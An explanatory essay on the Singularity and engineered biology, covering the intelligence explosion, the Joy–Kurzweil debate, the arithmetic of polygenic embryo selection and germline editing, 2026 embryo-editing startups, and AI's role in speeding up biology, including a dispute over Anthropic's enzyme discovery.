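# The Singularity and engineered biology: what happens if artificial intelligence and human bioenhancement develop together

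## What is the Singularity, and how does engineered biology enter into it?

The Singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast and too deep for people to predict what follows. The name comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which the usual rules stop holding. Most writing on the subject is about machines, but the intelligence could also belong to people whom engineered biology had made far more intelligent than anyone now alive.

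In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating toward "some essential singularity" in human history, an early use of the word. The modern sense comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) read von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge meant the creation of superhuman minds. He argued that animals adapt only as fast as natural selection works, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and us, and could make more intelligent successors on a shorter time scale.

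### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker, described that last step before Vinge did, in an essay for the collection *The Scientist Speculates* (1962). Suppose engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Good guessed that one with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but that going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. If engineers then educated that machine, taught it how it was built, and asked it to design a larger and more economical one, Good thought science would develop explosively.

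Three years later, Good turned the sketch into an argument, which Vinge quotes. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Today the term means a feedback loop in which an intelligent system improves the means of making intelligence, so that each round makes the next one stronger. An intelligence explosion is a proposed cause of the Singularity, so the two terms are not interchangeable.

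Good (1965) called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. That condition covers most of what researchers now call alignment, which means making a powerful agent's goals compatible with human interests. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* still opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

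The argument's premises imply a series of improving machines, but they don't fix the size of the steps. If every improvement makes the next one harder to find, the series can flatten out. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint with his later comments, Vinge (2013) thought the best case against the Singularity was that engineers might never learn to organise powerful hardware into a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the effectiveness of software, *E*, grows at most with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware, *H*. If *E* = *k* log *H*, then doubling *H* adds the fixed amount *k* log 2 to *E*, however large *H* already is. Hardware that doubles on a regular schedule would then raise *E* at a constant rate, without an explosion.

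People who accept the loop still disagree about its pace. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book of the same name, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) described one scenario in which a "seed AI" rewrites itself in ever shorter cycles and within weeks or hours reaches superintelligence, a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant domain. He also allowed for a more gradual scenario. Vinge called the fast version a hard takeoff, lasting a few hundred hours, and contrasted it with a soft takeoff lasting decades or perhaps more than a century. He thought people could plan for a soft takeoff but saw little hope of planning for a hard one.

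### Vinge's four routes

Vinge listed four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the natural human intellect.

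Vinge remarked that the routes through computers, networks and interfaces depend in large part on better computer hardware. Because hardware had improved steadily for decades, he wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. His forecast is therefore based on the machine routes, and the 1993 paper mentions biology as a further possibility without giving a date. In the 2013 reprint he added that the biological route also depends on hardware, "in an indirect way". He did not explain how, but he probably meant that biologists need computers to read and interpret genomes.

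Vinge called the strategy of building on people "intelligence amplification" and thought it very likely an easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He had mainly networks and interfaces in mind, but the same reasoning applies to genes and drugs. Bostrom also wanted people to pursue biological enhancement vigorously, including infant nutrition, cleaner air, memory drugs, genetic selection and genetic engineering. In the longer run, however, he expected machines to overtake enhanced humans, because an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one and a copied machine starts with everything its predecessors learned, whereas each human child has to learn from scratch.

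In The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs at most 10^16 calculations per second, and all human brains together about 10^26. He expected changes to the genome to leave both figures roughly the same while machine capacity kept growing exponentially. This argument is reasonable for the very long run but weaker for the next few decades, because people whose brains have about the same raw capacity already differ enormously in what they can work out. Bioenhancement could therefore raise ability a good deal without increasing the number of calculations a brain performs per second.

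### Joy, Kurzweil and the grouping of technologies

Kurzweil also took part in the encounter that first brought AI and engineered biology to a wide public as a single subject. In the autumn of 1998, he and Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, both spoke at a technology conference at Lake Tahoe. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) describes what happened in the hotel bar afterwards. Joy was sitting with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument that he and Searle had been having on a panel. Kurzweil held that technology would improve at an accelerating rate and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that robots could not be conscious. Joy had thought of Kurzweil's predictions as science fiction and was taken aback to hear someone he respected call them a near-term possibility. Kurzweil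 gave him part of a forthcoming book, and reading it made him more uneasy.

Joy's article grouped genetics, nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics as GNR. His reason was that engineered organisms, tiny machines and robots can all copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Kurzweil used the same grouping in The Futurist, but because he saw "three overlapping revolutions" that each supply tools to the others. He explained there that by robotics he meant chiefly artificial intelligence.

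Kurzweil's reason holds up better for human enhancement. Joy feared engineered disease because pathogens, like software, can copy themselves. Enhanced people would have children at the same rate as everyone else, so self-replication is no reason to fear them.

Joy and Kurzweil started from a shared picture, but Joy called for "relinquishment", the abandonment of whole fields of research, while Kurzweil wanted to press on with safeguards. The historian Bess (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bioenhancement, and the Singularity*, wrote that both men viewed the prospect with awe, mixed with elation in Kurzweil's case and horror in Joy's. Their practical disagreement was narrower. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, shared Joy's worry about self-replicating technologies and often defended him against people who thought them infeasible. He accepted that researchers should give up certain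 specific capabilities, but rejected giving up broad fields. A few years later the two co-wrote a newspaper article criticising the online publication of a pandemic virus's genome.

Kurzweil based his confidence in the Singularity on a claim about the rate of progress, which also makes his idea of it different from Vinge's. He defined it as a future *period* in which technological change is so fast and far-reaching that it irreversibly alters human life. He held that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If so, the twenty-first century would contain about 10/ln 2 × (2^10 − 1), or nearly 15,000, years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, which is roughly the "order of 20,000" he announced. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has an agreed way to measure a year of progress.

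Bess doubted that progress would follow an exponential curve indefinitely but gave a simpler reason to expect rapid change. Many more people now work in science, engineering and technology, inside institutions set up to produce innovation. These fields employed 0.03% of American workers in 1850, 1.1% in 1950 and 4.2% in 2001.

Kurzweil's predictions have had mixed results so far. He expected society to feel the full effects of the genetic revolution by 2020, the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025, and "strong" AI, a machine that can outthink people, around 2029. The date for genetics passed without anything like the near-elimination of disease he described, and nobody has built the molecular assemblers he had in mind. The AI prediction could still come true, and it seems far less far-fetched than it did in 2006.

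### Two meanings of "engineered biology"

Engineered biology covers two activities that share many tools but raise different problems: changing people, and changing other organisms, including the viruses and bacteria that cause disease. Joy treated them separately. He worried that if people re-engineered themselves into separate and unequal species, they would undermine the equality on which democracy rests, but he said his main concern with genetic engineering was the narrower one that someone might release an engineered plague.

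Human enhancement and pathogen engineering differ most in how their effects spread. An enhanced person affects the world over decades, whereas a pathogen can spread without anyone's consent. Enhancement also requires a clinic and willing patients or parents. AI matters to both activities. For pathogens, researchers try to measure uplift, which is how much better a person can do something with a tool than without it.

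Bioenhancement is the usual term for changing human biology to raise a person's abilities above what they would otherwise be, as opposed to treating disease. The line between the two is blurry, since a drug that restores memory in one patient may improve it in another. Bioenhancement that raises intelligence is called human intelligence amplification, and "strong" amplification means a gain of roughly 30 IQ points or more. Thirty points is two standard deviations, which would move an average person above about 98% of the population. That person would still not be more intelligent than everyone now living, so strong amplification would meet Vinge's condition only if it started with people who are already exceptional or produced a much larger gain.

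**Embryo selection** uses genetic testing to choose among embryos without altering their DNA. In fertility treatment, a clinic usually creates several embryos. Staff can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. Having more embryos to choose from gives them a better chance of finding one with a high score. In vitro gametogenesis, which makes eggs or sperm from other cells in the laboratory, attracts interest partly because it could greatly increase the number of embryos.

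**Germline editing** alters the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell. If the edit works as intended, every cell of the resulting person carries it. That person's descendants can inherit the edit, as well as any mistakes made in the process. In principle, editing could produce combinations of genetic variants that no embryo of the same parents would have had by chance. But intelligence depends on a very large number of variants with tiny effects, so a single edit would do little to raise it.

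**Changes to a living person's body** include drugs, gene therapy that alters cells in one organ or tissue, and implanted devices such as brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a computer. They do not normally pass to children. Their main attraction is that they could act on adults now, whereas a child from a selected or edited embryo needs about twenty years to grow up. But they have to work on a brain that has already formed.

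### How AI and biology bear on each other

Twenty years is a long time at AI's recent pace. In 2009, Bostrom did not think human-level machine intelligence was imminent. In October 2026, with about four years of Vinge's window left, general-purpose AI systems write and repair large computer programs, solve some research-level problems in mathematics, and complete technical tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. Developers use these systems to help build the next ones, an early, partial form of Good's loop, though people still set the research priorities and step in when the work goes wrong. Specialists disagree about how close these systems are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a machine that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, and about what would qualify. No machine has met Good's much higher standard of far surpassing every person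 at every intellectual activity.

Against that background, biology and AI meet in three ways.

*Biology as a route to superintelligence.* Good's argument applies to people as well as machines, at least in theory. Improving human biology is an intellectual activity, so more intelligent people should be better at it, and their successors better still. But with embryos, each round of improvement takes a human generation, whereas Bostrom's seed AI might need only hours. A purely biological explosion would therefore almost have to be a soft takeoff.

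Artificial intelligence could speed up biological research. Bostrom listed human enhancement among the technologies that a superintelligence could develop quickly, along with "weapons of all kinds". Weaker systems may also help by finding patterns in genomes or proposing experiments. Faster research does not guarantee that the benign results come first, and it cannot make children grow up faster.

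*Enhancement as a response to AI.* Some people hope that more intelligent humans would solve alignment, or at least keep up with the machines well enough to stay in charge of them. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the magazine version of his paper, Vinge wrote that he had hoped amplifying human intelligence would offer clearly safer approaches to the Singularity, but could say only that it might give people more options.

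The hope that human enhancement can help people respond to AI is in tension with the expectation that AI will deliver enhancement. If strong enhancement depends on very powerful AI, it will arrive after the danger it was meant to address. For the plan to work, AI would have to become good enough to speed up biology well before it became dangerous, leaving enough time for enhanced people to do useful work. With embryo selection or germline editing, that would have to include time for the children to grow up.

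## How much could genetics raise human intelligence?

If a couple used the genetic predictors available in 2026 to choose among ten embryos, their child's expected IQ would rise by two to seven points. A gain of 30 points or more would need laboratory techniques that nobody has yet made work in humans. Both estimates depend on how well researchers can predict intelligence from DNA, especially differences in intelligence between siblings.

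### How a polygenic score works

Human genomes differ from one another at millions of sites. At a typical site a person carries zero, one or two copies of a particular variant. To find out which variants go with higher intelligence, researchers run a genome-wide association study. They collect DNA and cognitive test results from several hundred thousand people and estimate, one variant at a time, how much the average result changes with each extra copy. A polygenic score adds up those estimates for one person's genome:

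*S* = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃ + …

Here *x*₁ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) the person carries at the first site, *b*₁ is the estimated effect of one copy, and so on through thousands of sites.

Each genetic variant typically has a tiny effect, but the effects add up. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) give height as an example in *Heritable polygenic editing*. One copy of a typical variant adds about a millimetre or less, yet a score that combines some 12,000 sites has a standard deviation of about 4 cm.

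The usual measure of a genetic score's quality is *R*², the share of the variation in a trait that the score predicts. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues put it at about 0.05 for intelligence and 0.25 for height in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). Published scores for cognitive abilities have since reached about 0.11 among unrelated people. The correlation between genetic score and test result is still only 0.33, so many people with high genetic scores do badly on the test.

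A genetic score can predict a trait without containing the variants that cause it. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a variant with no effect of its own is often inherited with a nearby one that does affect the trait, and works as a marker for it. Markers are good enough for prediction, but they are a serious problem for gene editing because changing a marker doesn't change the trait.

### Siblings, strangers and ancestry

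The results of a study of unrelated people also reflect differences between families. If educated parents carry some variant slightly more often than other parents and also read to their children more, children with the variant will do better on tests even if it has no effect on the brain. Differences in ancestry between regions can mislead researchers in the same way. People also tend to choose partners of similar intelligence and education, which concentrates helpful variants in the same families, so the estimated effect of each variant includes part of the effects of the others.

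None of this helps a couple compare their own embryos, because siblings have the same parents and ancestry. Each embryo inherits a random selection of the parents' variants. A genetic score can distinguish between the embryos only through the direct effects of the variants it includes and of nearby variants that tend to be inherited with them.

Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, measured how much predictive power survives this restriction. Using data from a long-running British twin study, they compared unrelated people with pairs of non-identical twins, who are as genetically similar as ordinary siblings but are the same age. In early adulthood, the score's standardised effect on general cognitive ability was 0.30 among unrelated people and 0.15 between twins. For adult height the figures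 were 0.61 and 0.53, a much smaller loss. Because *R*² is the square of the correlation, halving the correlation cuts *R*² to a quarter, from 9% to about 2%.

Lin and colleagues object to calling the family component a bias because it helps predict how unrelated children will do. That is a fair point for a school psychologist, but the family component doesn't help parents choose between their own embryos.

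Scores also lose accuracy in people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study's participants, a weakness that *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* calls poor portability. Variants differ in frequency between populations, and a marker inherited with an influential variant in one population may not be inherited with it in another. Most large studies have used people of European ancestry.

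### The gain from choosing among embryos

Each parent passes on a random half of their DNA, so an embryo's score is the average of its parents' scores plus a random deviation. Let *V* be the variance of the score in the population. If people mate at random with respect to the score, the average of two parents' scores has variance *V*/2. The next generation still has variance *V*, so the random deviation accounts for the other *V*/2. Siblings share the parental average and differ only in the deviation, so the standard deviation of their scores is √(*V*/2).

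IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the score predicts a share *R*² of its variance, so in IQ points *V* = 15² × *R*². The expected gain from taking the highest-scoring of *n* embryos, compared with taking one at random, is then

gain = *E*ₙ × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

where *E*ₙ is the expected value of the best of *n* draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations. *R*² has to be the share that direct genetic effects predict, for the reason that Lin and colleagues' twins illustrate.

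For ten embryos, *E*ₙ is about 1.54. With *R*² = 0.05 the spread among siblings is 2.4 points and the gain is 3.6 points. With *R*² = 0.15 the spread is 4.1 points and the gain 6.3. Tripling the score's predictive power raises the gain by only about 73%, because of the square root, and adding embryos helps even less:

| Embryos | Best draw (SD) | Gain at *R*² = 0.05 | Gain at *R*² = 0.15 | Gain at *R*² = 0.50 |
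|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 24.3 |

The last column reproduces the best-known estimate in this field. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed that predicted IQ would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. They estimated a gain of about 4 points from selecting the better of two embryos, 11.5 from the best of ten, and about 24 from the best of a thousand. That spread corresponds to *R*² = 0.50, roughly the whole heritability of intelligence. No genetic score has come close to that accuracy, in 2014 or since, so the estimates are best read as what selection could do if genetic prediction were about as good as it can get.

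Five years later, Karavani and colleagues put realistic numbers into the same kind of model. They combined real people's genomes on a computer to make simulated embryos, scored them, and found an average gain of about 3 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos and 2.5 from choosing among five. Scores have since improved, so this estimate is now mainly of historical interest, but their finding about the uncertainty around the average still holds. In their hypothetical case with average parents, ten embryos and a future score with *R*² = 0.15, the chosen child would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125 and about one chance in four of falling below the population average.

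They also looked at 28 large families with grown children and asked what would have happened if the parents had picked the child with the highest genetic score for height. That child was the tallest in only 7 families and was shorter than the average sibling in 5. At the time, the height score was several times stronger than any score for intelligence.

Real couples would gain less than the table suggests. A typical cycle of fertility treatment yields about five viable embryos, and the share with the wrong number of chromosomes rises from roughly 35% when the mother is 35 to 60% when she is 40. The top-ranked embryo may also fail to implant. If each transfer has a 50% chance of leading to a birth and the clinic transfers embryos in order of rank, the expected gain with five embryos and *R*² = 0.15 falls from 4.8 points to about 2.7, because couples often end up with their second or third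 choice.

Parents will probably care about traits other than intelligence. If they give equal weight to four unrelated traits, they gain half as much in each as they would by selecting for it alone. Embryos also vary less than the formula assumes if their parents are genetically similar.

### How good are the newest scores?

Companies that sell embryo selection need scores that predict differences between siblings, because their customers always compare genomes from a single family, as Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* points out. One such company, Herasight, released its own validation in 2026, which RiotIQ's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* summarised for a general audience. Herasight's researchers tested their score on 4,642 British sibling pairs that they had not used to build it. The score's correlation with a short reasoning test was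 0.36 between siblings, compared with 0.41 without the restriction to siblings.

A test that takes a few minutes is a noisy measure of ability, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate a correlation between siblings of about 0.45, or *R*² = 0.20. With ten embryos, that gives a gain of about 7 points, compared with about 2.5 points for Lin and colleagues' correlation of 0.15.

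Differences in method explain some of this disagreement. Herasight's score draws on many cognitive and related traits, whereas Lin and colleagues used a simpler score from a single older study and did not correct for noise in the tests. Herasight also found a similar correlation in 736 pairs of American siblings, so the result does not seem to be specific to the British data. But the two groups also disagree about how much of the correlation remains between siblings, which is a more basic question than how strong their scores are. Lin and colleagues found that about half remains, while Herasight found that 88% does and says that a score made from public data behaves in much the same way.

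Outsiders can't fully check Herasight's result because the company keeps its method and weights secret. One of the three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper for that reason, and the editor who accepted it acknowledged that nobody can independently verify the headline predictions. The most useful next step would be for an academic group to test the score on siblings whose data Herasight has never seen.

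Even Herasight's own numbers are lower for customers without European ancestry. In the American sample, the score kept about 66% of its strength among African American children and 59% among East Asian American children, though the second figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 136 children. The gain would shrink proportionally, from 7 points to 4 or 5.

Karavani and colleagues projected that better scores, from a study of ten million people, would raise the gain from selecting among ten embryos to about 7 points. If Herasight's corrected figure is right, better statistical methods have already reached that gain with far fewer people. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, which is sceptical of the industry, puts the upper bound for ten embryos at about 6 points, even with the best score that association studies could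 produce. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis that uses data from 2016 and 2017, puts it at 9. In the formula, these limits correspond to *R*² of roughly 0.14 and 0.30, so the two analyses differ mainly on how much of the variation in intelligence the common variants directly explain. By either estimate, selecting once from a normal number of embryos would gain far less than 30 points.

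Selecting for one trait can also change others. Variants associated with higher intelligence tend to go with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders but, as Karavani and colleagues noted, a higher risk of autism and anorexia. Herasight looked for such effects among American children and found mostly favourable associations, with no increase in autistic traits. This is mildly reassuring, but the children were only nine or ten years old, and the study compared unrelated children.

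### Many generations in a dish

In vitro gametogenesis could supply more embryos to choose from, but going from ten embryos to a hundred raises the expected gain by only about 63%. Repeating the selection could raise it more. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years, but thought stem cell-derived gametes could make very large changes possible.

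The EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* traces the procedure of that name to a 2009 proposal by Shulman. A laboratory would create embryos, pick the ones with the highest genetic scores for intelligence, grow stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make the next set of embryos. Nobody would be born until the last round, so several generations of selection would take a fraction of the time one human takes to grow up.

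If every round worked as well as the first, five rounds of selecting the best of ten embryos would add about 32 IQ points at *R*² = 0.15. Later rounds would almost certainly add less, because selection uses up the variation that the score measures and recombination separates some genetic markers from the variants they stand in for.

The main technical obstacle, according to EA Forum, is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Biologists have raised healthy mice from laboratory-made eggs, but Karavani and colleagues judged in 2019 that such methods were not close to being usable in humans. Safety would be harder to establish than for ordinary embryo selection, because the child's genome would have passed through several rounds of cell culture without producing a living person in between whose health could reveal a problem.

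### Editing many variants at once

Germline editing could in principle write the preferred variant at every site. If that variant makes up a fraction *p* of the copies in the population, and each copy has effect *b*, then editing both copies in a genome adds 2(1 − *p*)*b* on average. The best targets are therefore rare variants with large effects, since nearly everyone would gain two copies.

Visscher and colleagues used this logic to model several common diseases. For each disease they took the sites that association studies had already linked to it, assumed that the variants there were the true causes, and ranked them by how much an average person stood to gain from an edit. They then calculated how far editing the top ten would lower the lifetime risk:

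- coronary artery disease, from 6% to 0.1%;
- type 2 diabetes, from 10% to 0.2%;
- schizophrenia, from 1% to 0.1%;
- Alzheimer's disease, from 5% to under 0.6%;
- major depression, from 15% to 9%.

Five edits lowered predicted LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations. The effects on cholesterol, diabetes and heart disease are so large because some people carry rare, strongly protective variants.

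The model does not cover intelligence, although Visscher and colleagues say that future editing could conceivably change it greatly. Researchers have found no common variant that affects intelligence as strongly as the protective variants affect cholesterol. According to Visscher and colleagues, a typical variant shifts a trait by less than about 1% of a standard deviation, or 0.15 IQ points. If half the copies in the population are already the better version, editing a site would add at most about 0.15 points on average. A gain of 30 points would then take at least roughly 200 edits, all at the correct sites. Visscher and colleagues think that editing tens or hundreds of causal variants might become technically possible in about 30 years.

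Finding the correct sites to edit is hard because association studies mostly find markers, which are variants that tend to be inherited along with a nearby causal variant. Choosing an embryo by a marker works as long as the embryo also inherits the causal variant, but editing the marker leaves the causal variant unchanged. Few causal variants for common diseases are known with certainty. When Visscher and colleagues assumed that the top two sites for heart disease were only markers, the predicted reduction in risk fell from 32-fold to about 10-fold.

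They also list ways editing could do harm. Editing can cut or change DNA in the wrong place. Most variants affect several traits, and some that protect against one disease raise the risk of another. A variant may play a role early in development that studies of adults would miss. If natural selection has kept a trait near its current average, a large shift in either direction could reduce fertility or survival, and some edited embryos might not be viable.

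Alongside the analysis, Nature published a critical comment, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), which argues that the technology carries considerable risk for uncertain benefits. The New World reported the critics' view that trying it would be foolhardy because so much is still unknown about the links between genes and traits. It also wrongly described the 50-fold fall in diabetes as a fall "in the population". The figure applies only to people with edited genomes, who would be a small minority as long as most parents conceive without a clinic.

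Visscher and colleagues agree with their critics that this kind of editing is speculative and currently infeasible. The two sides disagree about whether it makes sense to publish striking numbers from a model whose main assumption, that the known variants are causal, is mostly untested.

Heavy editing could also take people outside the range in which anyone has observed the effects of genetic variants. The model assumes that these effects add up. That works well for people alive today, but an interaction between rare variants would not show up in the data if hardly anyone carries them together. Visscher and colleagues discuss one remedy, which is to allow only combinations that already occur naturally. They estimate that about one person in two billion carries ten protective variants against Alzheimer's, so a few people with that combination may be alive now.

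### Seven standard deviations

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen sets the most ambitious target in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He wants to create many people whose cognitive abilities are seven standard deviations above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 205, because he doubts that anyone less capable can solve the problems that AGI raises. About one person in 10¹² would reach that level by chance, so the expected number in a world of eight billion is roughly 0.01.

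He sees several ways to build the necessary genome. One is to edit stem cells. Another is iterated meiotic selection, in which a laboratory would repeatedly put cultured cells through meiosis, the division that makes eggs and sperm, and keep the best-scoring cells each time without creating embryos. A third, chromosome selection, would assemble a genome from individually chosen chromosomes. He estimates that iterated meiotic selection could raise a genome's polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations, for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work, if somebody first develops the cell-culture technique.

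Raising a child's polygenic score by ten standard deviations would raise intelligence by less than ten, because the score predicts intelligence imperfectly. Benson-Tilsen estimates the gain in intelligence by multiplying the gain in score by the correlation between the two. He takes this correlation to be at least one third, since published scores explain more than 12% of the variance in intelligence, and arrives at a gain of about 50 IQ points. By this estimate, ten standard deviations of selection would take a child of average parents only about halfway to the target.

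His conversion also uses a correlation among unrelated people, although only direct effects can carry over into an engineered genome. With Lin and colleagues' 0.15, the same ten standard deviations would add about 22 IQ points, and with Herasight's corrected 0.45, about 68. Reaching seven standard deviations of intelligence would require about 47 standard deviations of score on Lin and colleagues' figure and nearly 16 on Herasight's. Starting with exceptionally intelligent parents would reduce the increase needed.

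All these numbers rest on the assumption that the relationship stays linear far beyond any living person. Lin and colleagues found no sign of a bend, but almost everyone in their sample would have been within about three standard deviations of the average score. The nearest thing to a test is farm animals, whose productive traits breeders have pushed a long way by selection. Karavani and colleagues point out that dairy cattle and broiler chickens developed serious health problems as a result.

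Benson-Tilsen considers a related objection, which he calls Algernon's law: if a simple change to the brain had been beneficial overall, evolution would probably have made it already. He replies that selection in a laboratory can be much stronger than it was in nature, and that some old disadvantages no longer matter. For example, a brain that burns more energy is little handicap to someone with plenty to eat. This is a good reason to think some improvement is possible, but it doesn't establish how much. It would also be hard to know whether the target had been reached, since no test can be calibrated at a level nobody has ever reached.

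The current data make a gain of around 30 points plausible if the reproductive technology arrives and works safely. They don't rule out a gain of seven standard deviations but give little reason to expect one. Benson-Tilsen regards the biology as the main bottleneck. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes are active, and an embryo needs the right pattern to develop normally. Nobody yet knows how to give a cultured cell that pattern reliably.

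### What the companies are trying in 2026

Parents can already pay to have their embryos scored for intelligence. Herasight offers this service, and other firms screen for traits such as IQ and height as well as for disease. According to Visscher and colleagues, the first child born after screening with polygenic scores was a girl called Aurea.

Embryo editing is at a much earlier stage. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, whose DNA he had altered to try to protect them from HIV, and he went to prison for it. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who recently left academic research to help launch a biotech company, says in Undark (2026) that in six years in the field he saw no sign of anyone pushing embryo editing towards the clinic until several startups appeared in 2025.

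The best documented of them is Origin Genomics in New York. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, told NPR for *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company is at the very first step. Couples with severe inherited disorders in their families donate affected embryos. Origin's scientists take stem cells from these embryos and test whether their editing tools, some designed with the help of AI, can correct the mutation safely. The company's stated targets are diseases such as Huntington's, cystic fibrosis and Tay-Sachs, and Tie says she has no interest in anything beyond helping people have healthy children. She hopes the data will persuade Congress to lift the ban that stops American regulators from considering edited embryos for pregnancy.

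Preventive, a San Francisco startup, is doing similar work, according to NPR. Manhattan Genomics, another of these startups, has closed. Bootstrap Bio has been more open than Origin about wanting to move on from disease to enhancement.

Nucleus Genomics, which was involved in a recent embryo-editing study, describes itself as a natural pathway for bringing such technologies into clinical care, as part of a "full 'Genetic Optimization' stack". The Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group that opposes the industry, quotes this description in *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*.

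Some scientists doubt the disease-only assurances as well. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that he didn't think the companies were being honest about their reasons and that their real business was improving babies. Outsiders can't know what the founders privately intend, but they can more easily judge how far the technology is from raising intelligence. Origin is trying to correct one known mutation with a large effect. Raising intelligence by 30 points would take hundreds of accurate edits in the same embryo, mostly at sites researchers haven't yet identified. Success with Huntington's disease would make that project more respectable and provide better tools for it, but most of the genetic research would still remain to be done.

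## How much does AI speed up biology?

In 2026, AI can cut weeks or months from searching genetic databases, designing molecules and analysing laboratory data. It saves much less time once a project has to wait for animals to develop, patients to respond or children to grow up. A new treatment or enhancement usually goes through seven stages: idea, design, laboratory test, animal test, human trial, approval and use. AI helps most with the first three, but the later ones usually take most of the time.

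### Ideas, and a dispute over an enzyme

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, opened a biology laboratory in 2026 partly to see whether AI could come up with research ideas. Its scientists asked Claude to search a very large database of DNA sequences for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks independently, spent 21 hours on the search. They picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into the most widely used gene-editing tools. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks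 to months to do this kind of analysis.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) said the agents worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on X that the system might be a new mechanism for gene editing, but nobody has shown that yet. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic's scientists did not know what the system does and had not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal.

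Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that his group had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre told CNN he had put drafts of his dissertation into his private Claude account. He does not claim that Anthropic took the work deliberately, and says he couldn't prove it. He thinks that either information about the work reached the model through training or, more plausibly, Anthropic's scientists brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the announcement suggested. Anthropic denies using the group's work.

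Mestre's two explanations affect the 21-hour figure differently. If his drafts reached the model, the agents partly recovered something a person had already found. An outside group could test this by giving the same instructions to a model whose training ended before Mestre shared anything. If experts steered the search, the 21 hours don't include the years they had spent learning where to look. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

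Comparing 21 hours with a whole doctorate would also be unfair, because the agents found a pattern, but the experiments that might explain it have barely begun. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work in science is turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

### Design

A gene is a string of four chemical letters and a protein is a chain of twenty kinds of amino acid, so engineers can train a model on them much as they would on text. The model repeatedly guesses a missing or upcoming letter and adjusts itself when it is wrong. After enough sequences, its guesses reflect which combinations evolution has kept. To estimate the effect of a mutation, researchers compare the probability that the model gives to the sequence with and without it:

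score = log *P*(changed sequence) − log *P*(original sequence)

A very negative score means the mutation makes the sequence unlike those that have survived in nature, which is often a sign of damage. Scoring a mutation doesn't require examples of people who carry it.

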